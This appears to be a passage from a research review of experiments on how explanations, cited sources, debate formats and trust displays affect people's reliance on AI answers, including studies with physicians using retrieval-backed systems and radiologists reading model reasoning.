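Overall, people did about as well with the explanation as with the passages, and they took 1.0 minute per claim instead of 2.5. But when the explanation was wrong, they followed it 65% of the time and did worse than people who had seen only the claim. They spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on the others, which suggests that they usually didn't notice anything wrong. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic.

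The explanations didn't cause all of these errors, because the claims that ChatGPT got wrong were also harder for people. Even with the passages, people judged only 54% of them correctly. These claims were harder partly because evidence was missing. For 18.5% of all claims, the ten paragraphs lacked at least one sentence needed to check the claim, and ChatGPT was right on 68% of these, compared with 80% of the rest.

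Si and colleagues conclude that showing an explanation with the passages is no better than showing the passages alone. The combination took 2.7 minutes per claim, so it saved no time. But its estimated accuracy was the highest of the five groups, and with 16 people per group the experiment could easily have missed a gain of four points. Each group judged only about 70 claims for which the explanation was wrong.

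No display led participants to beat ChatGPT's own accuracy of 78%, except perhaps some individuals by chance. If the accuracy rates in the table held, explanations would give higher overall accuracy than passages whenever the system was right more than about 70% of the time. Passages were still the better choice for someone who mainly wants to avoid the system's mistakes.

### Explaining both sides of a claim

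Showing people explanations for and against a claim, instead of a single explanation, raised their accuracy from 35% to 56% when the single explanation was wrong and lowered it from 87% to 73% when that explanation was right. Both changes were statistically significant. Si and colleagues describe this as less overreliance with some loss of accuracy.

The result looks less favourable in a signal detection analysis, because people shown both explanations followed ChatGPT less often but seem to have been no better at telling when it was right. They agreed with 73% of its right verdicts and 44% of its wrong ones, a d′ of 0.76. People shown the single explanation agreed with 87% and 65%, a d′ of 0.74. The d′ was 0.91 for passages alone and 0.95 for passages with an explanation, though all four d′ values are rough.

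People who saw explanations both for and against a claim mostly compared how convincing they were. This works badly when a model can argue fluently for anything. For example, one false claim was that Joe Torre, a former manager of the New York Yankees, ranks third in baseball history with 2,326 managerial wins. The explanation against the claim correctly put him fifth, while the explanation in favour repeated that he was third and attributed this to Wikipedia. Readers could see that one explanation was wrong, but they had no passage to check which.

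ChatGPT sometimes failed to make a case for the wrong side, which helped people judge the claims. In about 27% of the reasons people gave, they said both explanations pointed to the same answer. For example, one claim referred to the only verified original sled from the film *Citizen Kane*, and ChatGPT acknowledged in both explanations that there was more than one. A model better at arguing for falsehoods would not give people this clue.

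### Links that readers can open

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied links to web pages, which readers must open before they can check anything. They first asked 16 people to think aloud while using ChatGPT. Each person answered three questions, such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, then tried them again with suggested follow-up prompts.

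On the first attempt, ChatGPT's first answer was right 34 times, and people ended up agreeing with it in 33 of those cases. It was wrong 13 times, and people agreed in 9. Their confidence when they agreed with wrong answers averaged 6.15 on a seven-point scale, slightly higher than when they agreed with right ones. Asking ChatGPT to explain itself again changed people's answers in only 3 of 47 second attempts, although their confidence rose in 19.

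Checking sources looked more useful. In 11 cases across both attempts, people answered correctly although ChatGPT was wrong, and in 7 of these they had checked sources. One participant accepted a wrong answer to a puzzle about doubling grains of rice on each square of a Go board, then looked at the sources and realised that ChatGPT had the size of the board wrong. But people who checked sources still accepted a wrong answer in 4 of 30 cases.

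Kim and colleagues then ran a preregistered experiment with 308 American adults. Participants answered eight factual questions with help from an invented system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and the researchers didn't tell participants how accurate it was or which answers were right. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither, and each participant saw every combination. ChatGPT wrote the explanations for both right and wrong answers. The links came from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and led to real pages that were relevant and generally accurate.

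| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

A display should lead people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Sources had this effect, but written explanations made people accept more answers of both kinds, right and wrong.

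The negative values of d′ mean that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This is because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. For these questions, the wrong answer usually sounds more plausible. Overall accuracy was 44.5% with the answer only and 52.6% with sources, compared with 50% for guessing. The differences between displays are therefore more informative than the absolute scores, which would probably be higher for ordinary questions.

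People could barely tell good explanations from bad ones. On a seven-point scale, they rated how well explanations without sources justified the answer at an average of 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Explanations also discouraged follow-up questions. People wanted to ask one 65% of the time when a wrong answer came alone, and 28% of the time when it came with an explanation.

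Participants accepted fewer wrong answers when they had links to sources, which suggests that the links did more than reassure them. Some wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, but others used the links to check. People rejected 37.0% of wrong answers when they opened a link, 24.2% when they had links but didn't open them, and 19.5% when they had no links. Those who opened a link still accepted 63% of wrong answers, even though the sources were accurate. Participants chose whether to open links, so those who did may already have been more careful or more doubtful.

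In both experiments, adding an explanation to the sources made people more likely to accept answers, and slightly more so when the answers were wrong. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, acceptance rose by about 7 points for right answers and 9 for wrong ones. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, agreement rose by 8 points for right verdicts and 11 for wrong ones. The smaller experiment is weak evidence by itself, but the similar results suggest that an explanation can undo part of the protection that sources give. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* draws a similar contrast between sources and explanations, but it isn't separate support because it relies on the experiment by Kim and colleagues.

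### Why an inconsistency can help

Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One supported the answer that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share just under half. Another supported the answer that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, but gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.

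People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with inconsistent explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. An inconsistency helps because readers can see that at least one statement is wrong without opening a source or knowing anything about the subject. In these examples, the figures in the explanation also gave the right answer. In others, like the two accounts of Joe Torre's ranking, readers would learn from a contradiction only that they need to look further.

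Si and colleagues found that people used the same clue. When people who had only an explanation rejected a wrong one, the most common reason (40.7%) was that it contradicted itself. In one example, ChatGPT called it false that Charles Evans Hughes, a former chief justice of the United States, died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then explained that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and that his grave is in the Bronx. One reader commented that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim.

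However, inconsistent explanations were hardly better than no explanation. People accepted about 73% of wrong answers that had no explanation, so the contradictions mostly cancelled the harm that the explanations would otherwise have done. Kim and colleagues also did not vary inconsistency at random. They used the three inconsistent explanations that ChatGPT happened to produce, and those questions may have been easier to get right for other reasons. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether a contradiction would make people reject a right answer.

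Kim and colleagues suggest using software to find and highlight inconsistencies in explanations. This would help people notice inconsistencies they would otherwise miss, much as red marking helped people notice contradicting sentences in the experiment by Chu and colleagues. It would not flag a wrong explanation that is consistent. If developers make explanations more coherent without making the answers more accurate, readers will lose one of the few signs of error they can spot unaided.

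### Explaining the verdict or the uncertainty

Sources may help more when people don't have to leave the page to read them. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites. Each claim came with an AI verdict, a certainty score and two evidence documents that opened with a click. Half the verdicts were wrong. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and the rest saw neither.

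One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The system labelled this false, with 31% certainty. According to the explanation of the verdict, the claim misrepresented a quotation whose author had written that a windmill on a good site could generate that much energy in three years or less. The explanation of uncertainty listed phrases in the evidence that agreed or conflicted with the claim, and showed whether each made the system more or less certain. The researchers expected the explanation of uncertainty to make people more careful.

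| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | People who opened all the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

Neither kind of explanation significantly changed how often people used the verdicts. Discrimination was almost identical across groups, with a d′ of about 1.0 in each. Some participants found the explanations of uncertainty contradictory or confusing, perhaps because a single explanation could list reasons to be both more and less certain.

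People with explanations opened fewer documents but judged the verdicts about as well. Warren and colleagues suggest that people often needed only the explanation or one document. They also argue that explanations need not cause overreliance when people can easily read the evidence. The results fit this view but don't rule out a harmful effect. Explaining the verdict raised the use of wrong verdicts by 4 points, with an uncertainty of about 8 points either way by a rough calculation. That range includes the increase that Kim and colleagues found when they added explanations to sources.

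The experiment also does not show how much the evidence itself helped. Participants said they used it in 67.8% of decisions, more often than anything else on the screen, but every group could open it, so there was no group without evidence for comparison.

Participants also chose between using the AI's verdict and opting to "do more research", rather than between accepting and rejecting an answer. In early trials, people had judged the claims directly and often read the evidence while ignoring the AI, so the researchers changed the task to draw attention back to its verdict. With these options, someone who knew the verdict was wrong and someone who was merely unsure would both choose more research. Much of the low use of wrong verdicts may therefore reflect doubt that people never resolved.

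The certainty scores influenced participants even though the researchers had balanced high and low scores across right and wrong verdicts. Participants used 62.6% of verdicts with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty. They also looked for other signs of quality, and some took statistics in a document as a sign that its unnamed source was respectable.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis, reprints this paper as a chapter. Its comparison of the two kinds of explanation and its positive correlation between people's trust ratings and their use of the AI's advice therefore come from the same experiment. The paper also reports negative correlations between trust and use of the advice within each group, of −0.35, −0.17 and −0.35. These could hardly produce a positive correlation overall, because the groups barely differ in either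 measure. They probably describe the correlation between trust and use of the evidence instead, since their average is −0.29, the figure the paper gives for that correlation.

### Citations and code in a data chatbot

Some answers come from calculations that no web page can confirm. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, built citations that link a number to the steps that produced it. If a chatbot reports that 31.3% of shoppers abandoned their carts, a reader can hover over the figure to see which shoppers it includes and how the system calculated it. Many chatbots show the program code instead.

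The researchers tested the two displays on statements about visits to an online shop. In each of two experiments, 90 people saw citations, code or neither, and rated each statement from −3 (very inaccurate) to 3 (very accurate). In one experiment, all ten statements were right, and people rated them 2.55 on average with citations, 2.44 with code and 0.93 with neither. Because there were no wrong statements to reject, these ratings show only that both displays reassured people.

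The other experiment included four wrong statements. According to one, the United States had over 2,000 times as many visits as Colombia, but the true figure was 1,844. Another was about shoppers aged 45 to 70 but relied on a calculation that covered all ages.

| Display | Rating of right statements | Rating of wrong statements |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Code | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Citations | 2.79 | −2.17 |

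Without help, people rated the wrong statements slightly higher than the right ones. With citations, they told the two apart very well. But the citations for wrong statements also marked the error in red, so people may have been responding to the colour without following the calculation. A fairer comparison with code would leave the errors unmarked or mark them in both displays.

The result for code is less striking but easier to interpret, because nothing on the screen pointed out the errors. Sixteen of the 30 people who saw code had little or no programming experience, yet as a group they rated wrong statements well below right ones. The code came with comments and printed results, which may have been enough to reveal some mismatches. Participants rated accuracy, and Law and colleagues caution that they did not test whether people would make better decisions.

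People who saw citations also rated the chatbot less reliable overall than people who saw code did (0.77 against 1.80), although it had made the same four errors for both groups. Citations, the better display, lowered trust in the system because they made its mistakes visible.

### Hearing one side or both

Readers who see only the quotations an advocate chose have much less to check. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), writers argued for right and wrong answers to questions about short stories and supported their arguments with quotations. Judges had 90 seconds to look at the story. They were right 63–70% of the time with the story alone, 72–74% with quotations from both sides, and 68–72% with both the quotations and the arguments, depending on the type of question.

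Adding the arguments to the quotations didn't help judges. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) found in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* that rebuttals didn't help either. Judges answered correctly 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.2% with arguments and rebuttals, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither experiment included judges who were given only one side's arguments.

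*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compared two opposing debaters with a single debater, using judges who could not read the story being debated. Judges were right 84% of the time after hearing two human debaters, and 74% after hearing one who argued for the wrong answer half the time. They could also question the debaters and ask for more rounds. About half the errors with a single debater came from the debater obscuring relevant evidence, which an opponent could have quoted. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges were no more accurate with two debaters than with one.

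The advocates' skill may explain some of this. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that making a single adviser more persuasive lowered the accuracy of AI judges, while making two opposing debaters more persuasive raised it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested human judges on claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after an AI debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consulting a single AI adviser.

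In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The chatbot could substantially raise or lower their belief in the theory, depending on which side the researchers told it to argue. People who heard the case for the conspiracy also reported more trust in AI, but a later correction reversed the rise in belief.

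Reading arguments for both sides therefore helps people when the system is as likely to be wrong as right, but it does not help reliably. It has not clearly worked better than just reading quotations or passages. When the system is usually right, it can cause more errors than it prevents, because a well-written case for the wrong answer can persuade readers. In Si and colleagues' study, participants' accuracy fell by 14 points on the claims that ChatGPT had judged correctly, which made up more than three-quarters of the total.

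## Physicians judging answers with cited sources

Most people in the experiments so far knew little about the questions they were judging. Physicians know far more about medical questions, and their training might help them notice when a source doesn't support an answer. Many already use AI tools that cite the medical literature. Truveta's *650,000 American physicians. One AI tool* (2026) reports, from company figures, that about 650,000 US physicians, nearly two-thirds of the total, actively use one such tool, OpenEvidence.

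### How physicians used CORA's sources

Chanda and colleagues built CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions from clinical guidelines and a textbook. It searches for relevant passages, checks whether it has found enough, and searches up to twice more if it hasn't. A language model then answers from the ten best passages and lists the ones it used. In the experiment, the model was Llama 4 Scout, which a clinic could run on its own computers.

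The 46 physicians came from 21 countries, and all but three had finished their residency. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each one, they chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer and rated whether each cited passage contained enough information to support it. Finally, they kept or changed their own answer. They never learned which answers were right.

Each passage had support highlights on sentences relevant to the question or any of the options. The model that added them was not shown which option CORA had chosen, so the highlights could not favour it. The researchers hid the sources' names so that a guideline's reputation would not affect the ratings.

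Over 736 decisions, physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Other counts in the paper can be used to work out how these changes depended on CORA's answer.

| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician right at first | Physician right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 73% | 90% |
| Wrong | 92 | 52% | 34% |

Physicians switched from a wrong answer to the right one 110 times, and CORA was right every time. They gave up a right answer 23 times, and CORA was wrong in 17 of those cases. In the other six, physicians gave up an answer that CORA had also chosen, perhaps by accident. CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so physicians would have scored higher by always taking its answer.

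Their ratings of the passages were closely related to whether they changed their minds. The table covers cases where either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both. Perceived support means the physician thought at least one passage supported CORA's answer.

| | Perceived support | No perceived support |
|---|---|---|
| Switched from a wrong answer to CORA's right one | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
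| Kept a right answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When physicians thought a cited passage supported CORA's advice, they switched from a wrong answer to CORA's right one 77% of the time, but they also switched from a right answer to CORA's wrong one 65% of the time. Their decision therefore depended only weakly on whether CORA was right. When they saw no support, they almost never gave up a right answer, but they kept two-thirds of the wrong answers that CORA could have corrected.

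### Why a useful cue can do harm

CORA was right more often when physicians thought the passages supported its answer. Three physicians rated each of 192 questions. CORA was right on 143 of the 154 where at least two of them saw support (92.9%), and on 25 of the other 38 (65.8%). But 11 of its 24 wrong answers also looked supported to at least two of the physicians.

A cited passage can be accurate and on topic without settling the question. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman with a very fast heartbeat and poorly controlled asthma. The usual first treatment is adenosine, which can dangerously narrow the airways of someone with asthma, so the right answer is another drug, verapamil. A guideline passage recommending adenosine for this heart rhythm would be accurate, but it would seem to support the wrong answer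 unless the physician remembered the asthma.

Chanda and colleagues rightly call the low figure of 8 in 23 a safety risk, but it doesn't show that physicians gave perceived support too much weight. The 23 cases include only those in which perceived support was misleading, and any useful but imperfect cue would look harmful in such cases.

The physicians would have done better by switching to CORA's answer more often. CORA was right in 121 of the 144 disagreements with perceived support, and in 50 of the 75 without it. Switching every time would have given 171 right answers, but the physicians ended with 141. They kept 61 wrong answers that CORA would have corrected, and changed 17 right answers to wrong ones.

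If a warning had made the physicians switch as rarely when they saw support as when they saw none, they would have avoided about 13 harmful changes but lost about 52 corrections. A harmful change and a missed correction both end in a wrong answer, so such a warning would usually do more harm than good. It seems better to make perceived support a more reliable sign that an answer is correct. Chanda and colleagues suggest that systems indicate whether a source proves the answer or only matches its subject.

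### Whether perceived support causes the switch

The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer and choosing their own. A physician who realised they had made a slip may then have read the passages generously, while one who was sure of their own answer may have read the same passages strictly and found the gap. In either case, the physician's confidence would explain both the rating and the decision, and the passage might have little effect. The researchers told physicians to judge support separately from whether they believed the answer, and repeated this above every rating, but people may not be able to separate the two.

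The existing data would allow a partial check. Three physicians rated most of the questions, so the ratings of two could be used to predict whether the third switched. These predictions should be fairly accurate if the passages themselves persuade people, but much less accurate if each physician sees support mainly because they have already decided to switch. Difficult questions could still distort the comparison.

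The harmful cases are also few. The 95% interval for keeping a right answer is 17% to 53% despite perceived support and 79% to 100% without it. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, but its size is very uncertain. The intervals account for several decisions by the same physician but not for several physicians answering the same question, so a few deceptive questions could have produced much of the gap. If a few of the exam's official answers were out of date, some of the 15 abandoned answers might not be mistakes.

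Llama 4 Scout answered about 87% of the eligible exam questions correctly, while GPT-5 in the same system reached 93%, and newer models are stronger still. The experiment can't show whether a stronger model's mistakes would look more or less supported. The researchers also drew questions only from the 45.5% of the collection for which CORA rated the evidence it found as sufficient, so poor evidence may be more common in ordinary use.

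Every physician saw CORA's answer and its passages together, so the experiment does not show that the sources produced the gain in accuracy. Some of the gain may have come from the answer alone, or from a second look at the question. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* reports that one radiologist scored 51% on 104 questions unaided and 68% with passages that a system had retrieved. This hints that passages can help without an answer, but the result comes from a single person who answered the same questions twice.

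To settle the cause, researchers would have to assign the evidence at random. Chanda and colleagues propose pairing right and wrong answers with passages that support them, only match the topic or contradict them, and with no passage. A wrong answer has no genuine support, so the researchers would need a passage that merely seems to support it. For the woman with asthma, the wrong answer, adenosine, could come with one of four displays:

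- the general recommendation to use adenosine
- a description of her heart rhythm that doesn't mention treatment
- the warning about asthma
- nothing

Physicians would first answer and state their confidence. Only half would then rate the passages, because having to rate them may change how carefully people read. If more physicians abandoned verapamil after seeing the general recommendation than after seeing no passage, the recommendation's apparent support would be the cause. If the rates were the same, the ratings in the CORA study probably reflected decisions physicians had already made.

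Detecting a rise in abandoned right answers from 35% to 50% would take a much larger study than CORA, which had 48 relevant cases in total. By a standard calculation, the larger study would need about 170 for each display. If half the advice were wrong and physicians began with the right answer 70% of the time, getting enough cases would take about 120 physicians answering 16 questions each. Allowing for repeated decisions by the same people would raise the number of physicians needed.

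### Heat maps and text on chest X-rays

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) came closer to a causal test, though it used explanations instead of cited sources. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays with help from a system that suggested one finding per image, such as pneumonia. The system's suggestions were right 70% of the time.

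Participants saw 20 images in each of four conditions: the suggestion alone, with a heat map, with a text explanation, or with both. The heat map coloured the regions that had most influenced the system. The text described the signs of the suggested finding in the style of a radiology report, as the system had learned to do. Three expert radiologists rated how much of each explanation was correct. Unlike the ratings in the CORA study, these could not reflect a participant's wish to agree with the system.

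Across all the images, accuracy was about the same with all four displays. But when the suggestion was wrong, people who saw only text were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than people who saw both text and heat maps, and 6.2 points less accurate than people who saw only heat maps. They did worst when the text beside a wrong suggestion was one of the better-rated explanations, which made them 10.1 points more likely to agree with the system than people who saw no explanation.

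An explanation can correctly describe a shadow on the lung and still attribute it to the wrong disease. A physician reading it is in a similar position to one reading an accurate passage beside a wrong answer. Because Kayser and colleagues could compare the explanatory text with no explanation at all, their result is better evidence that the text caused the agreement. It is not conclusive, because they didn't assign good and bad explanations at random and didn't adjust the main figures for the many comparisons they made.

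Text explanations also seem to have made people more willing to agree in general. When a correct suggestion came with a poorly rated explanation, people shown text were 6.6 points more accurate than people shown heat maps, because they were less put off by the errors in the explanation.

Heat maps and text together worked best when good explanations accompanied right suggestions and poor ones accompanied wrong suggestions. In these cases, accuracy was 6.3 points higher than with no explanation, though the paper also gives the gain as 4.3 points. A hospital couldn't show explanations only in these cases, because it would first have to know which suggestions were right. When good explanations accompanied wrong suggestions and poor ones accompanied right suggestions, showing heat maps and text together lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, a drop of borderline statistical significance.

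Participants preferred the text. They also thought the system with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both used the same underlying system.

### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

A newer experiment seems to contradict the finding about text. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 20 cases of varying difficulty to 101 American radiologists who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. One group worked without AI. The others saw one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw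 the plain diagnosis.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists catch the model's errors. The figures for wrong advice support this only when the reasoning is compared with the list.

| Display | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

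(The ranges cover cases with correct and incorrect explanations.)

Radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about as often when they saw its step-by-step reasoning as when they saw only the diagnosis. They may have been more willing to follow correct diagnoses when they saw the reasoning. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, compared with 75%), so the radiologists who saw the reasoning received better advice. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which the diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every group, the reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. They note that this leaves out cases where the help mattered most.

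The reasoning was wrong on only four of the 20 cases, so the 30% figure depends heavily on how tempting those four mistakes were. Still, a long written argument did not make these specialists follow wrong advice noticeably more often, while shorter text misled the non-specialists in the X-ray study.

Specialists may be better at checking reasoning in their own field, as experts seemed to be in the trivia experiments. Trainees in general practice made a similar point in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a German interview study. They often checked AI answers against guidelines or the cited sources, but said they needed enough knowledge of their own to notice a mistake.

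### Other trials with clinicians

Wrong AI advice can mislead physicians even when it cites no sources. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases after 20 hours of training in how to use and question AI. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases, and this group scored 14 points lower than the rest. The comparison group had error-free recommendations rather than none, so part of the gap comes from the help that correct advice gave them.

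In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians judged six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which were wrong. Half the physicians, chosen at random, also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a traffic light and a numerical rating for each recommendation, both from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging, but a single score can't show whether they rejected more wrong advice, accepted more right advice or did both.

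Trials with cited answers have more often asked clinicians what they prefer. In *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026), 30 urologists compared ChatGPT with UroBot, which shows a preview of the source text for each reference. They preferred UroBot and rated its sources much easier to verify. They also judged its recommendations correct 73% of the time, against 50% for ChatGPT, so some of their extra trust may have been deserved. The trial did not measure how often they accepted a wrong recommendation.

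Yan and colleagues had three physicians compare answers to 315 cases. The physicians preferred the reasoning of a model that could search guidelines and use other tools in 84% of cases, and they ranked its final answer first in 49%. The researchers counted a wrong answer in first place as overreliance. But the physicians had to rank three answers for each case, so one came first even when all three were wrong. This measure therefore can't show whether a physician would have acted on the wrong answer.

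Satisfaction may not reflect the quality of the citations either. Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026), in *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, asked five hospital physicians to rate answers to questions about their own patients. The ratings were unrelated to whether the cited papers were accurate or relevant. With only five physicians and mostly relevant citations, a modest relationship would have been hard to detect.

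OpenEvidence, the tool American physicians use most widely, seems to rarely invent references. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined 4,979 citations and confirmed none as fabricated. They did not test whether the cited papers supported OpenEvidence's claims, which physicians have to judge when they read its answers. Montefiore Medical Center has registered a trial comparing physicians who use OpenEvidence with physicians who use GPT-4. The trial should show which tool leads to better decisions, but it can't isolate the effect of the citations because the tools differ in too many other ways.

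## Experiments that ask people how much they trust cited answers

The largest experiment on citations asks people for ratings instead of decisions. Ratings take seconds to collect and can be used even for questions with no agreed answer, such as whether gun control reduces crime. If researchers assign displays at random, a difference in average ratings can show that a display changed how people feel about an answer. Trust is calibrated only if people also rate right answers higher than wrong ones.

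### When trust and good decisions part ways

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, measured trust and decisions in the same people. Participants judged from a photograph whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients in a plate of food, a task that did not involve question answering with sources. A simulated AI, right 75% of the time, gave its own answer and explained it by either showing four plates it had classed as similar or listing the main ingredients it had recognised.

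Sixty-five people made these decisions, using each explanation for half the plates. In a separate experiment, 183 people only predicted what the AI would decide. Researchers often use such stand-in tasks because realistic decisions cost more to study. Both groups rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the AI to assess the fat content of food.

| Explanation | Trust when predicting the AI | Trust when deciding | Correct decisions, AI right | Correct decisions, AI wrong |
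|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar plates | 3.55 | 3.44 | 78% | 63% |
| Ingredients | 3.40 | 3.68 | 81% | 48% |

People making decisions trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients than when it showed similar plates, but they caught fewer of its mistakes. Their discrimination (d′) was roughly 0.8 with ingredients and 1.1 with similar plates. In the stand-in task, people trusted the AI more when it showed similar plates, but they predicted its answers equally well with both explanations. A designer who relied on that task would therefore have chosen the better explanation only by luck.

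In another comparison, people who saw either explanation trusted the AI more than the 19 people who saw only its answer (3.56 against 3.17), and they also made more correct decisions (74% against 68%). Higher trust ratings can therefore accompany either better or worse decisions.

Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained about AI's hallucinations and weak mathematics but still relied on it heavily. They trusted human experts more but consulted them less, partly because of the social barriers to asking a person.

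### References beside Google's AI answers

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, recruited 4,927 American adults to rate answers from Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with its search results. Everyone read the same answers to nine queries on policy and public affairs, such as whether immigration takes jobs from US citizens or creates them, and only what appeared around the answers varied.

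Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that each answer was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. The researchers reversed the bias score and averaged all five scores. The table compares each display with the AI answer alone.

| Display | Change in trust | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| References with links | +0.091 | 0.03 |
| Uncertainty highlights | −0.157 | below 0.01 |
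| Same text as an ordinary search result | +0.043 | 0.27 |
| Share of users who found it helpful | +0.018 | 0.64 |
| Description of how AI search works | −0.011 | 0.77 |

(The p-values come from a check that reshuffled participants among the groups. They are safer than those in the main analysis, which treated nine ratings by one person as independent.)

References raised trust, but by less than a tenth of the typical spread in ratings. Li and Aral report that people trust AI answers less than ordinary search results, but that difference did not hold up after the reshuffling. People were still less willing to share the AI answers with a friend.

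To test the effect of bad references, the researchers made second versions of seven answers, each with one faulty link. The link was broken in five answers and led to an irrelevant page in two. People in the reference group saw the faulty version of three answers, chosen at random. A faulty link changed trust by −0.021 (standard error 0.014).

Li and Aral conclude that references raise trust whether or not they are valid. The result is consistent with that conclusion, but also with a fall in trust of about 0.05, more than half of what references added. For the two irrelevant links, the estimate was −0.009 with a standard error of 0.066, so the experiment could have missed an effect large enough to cancel the whole gain.

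The study did not vary whether the answers were true, so it can't show whether references made trust better or worse calibrated. All participants saw two answers that contained errors. One, about fighting inflation, included measures for fighting deflation and cited an article on how governments fight deflation. References clearly raised trust in that answer. The other gave too narrow an age range for a vaccine booster, and references had no clear effect on trust in it. Two answers on different subjects are too few to show how references affect trust in wrong answers generally.

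Participants learned that green highlights meant Google had found similar content, and orange meant it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Some answers had both colours and others only orange. Li and Aral report that trust fell in both cases, but that it was 0.338 points lower for answers with only orange than for answers with both. If about half the answers had each version, the average fall of 0.157 implies that trust fell by about a third of a point with orange alone and hardly at all with both colours.

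Lower trust may have been the right response to orange text, because the researchers used it for claims that had conflicting evidence online.

### Citations from other people's questions

Ding and colleagues let 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and the researchers cut them to three sentences. Participants saw zero, one or five citations and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Citations appeared as numbers in square brackets, and hovering over a number revealed a web address.

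The researchers found valid citations by searching Google for pages relevant to the finished answer, so even the valid citations were not the sources of the answer. With random citations, someone who asked how far away the moon is might get a page found for an earlier participant's question about cooking.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance. In a regression, having citations raised trust by 0.394 points, and trust was 0.268 points lower with random citations than with valid ones.

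The evidence that even random citations raised trust is weaker than Ding and colleagues suggest. The estimated gain is about 0.13 points from the regression and about 0.26 from the average ratings. Either could be due to chance, especially since each person gave ten ratings and the analysis treated them as independent.

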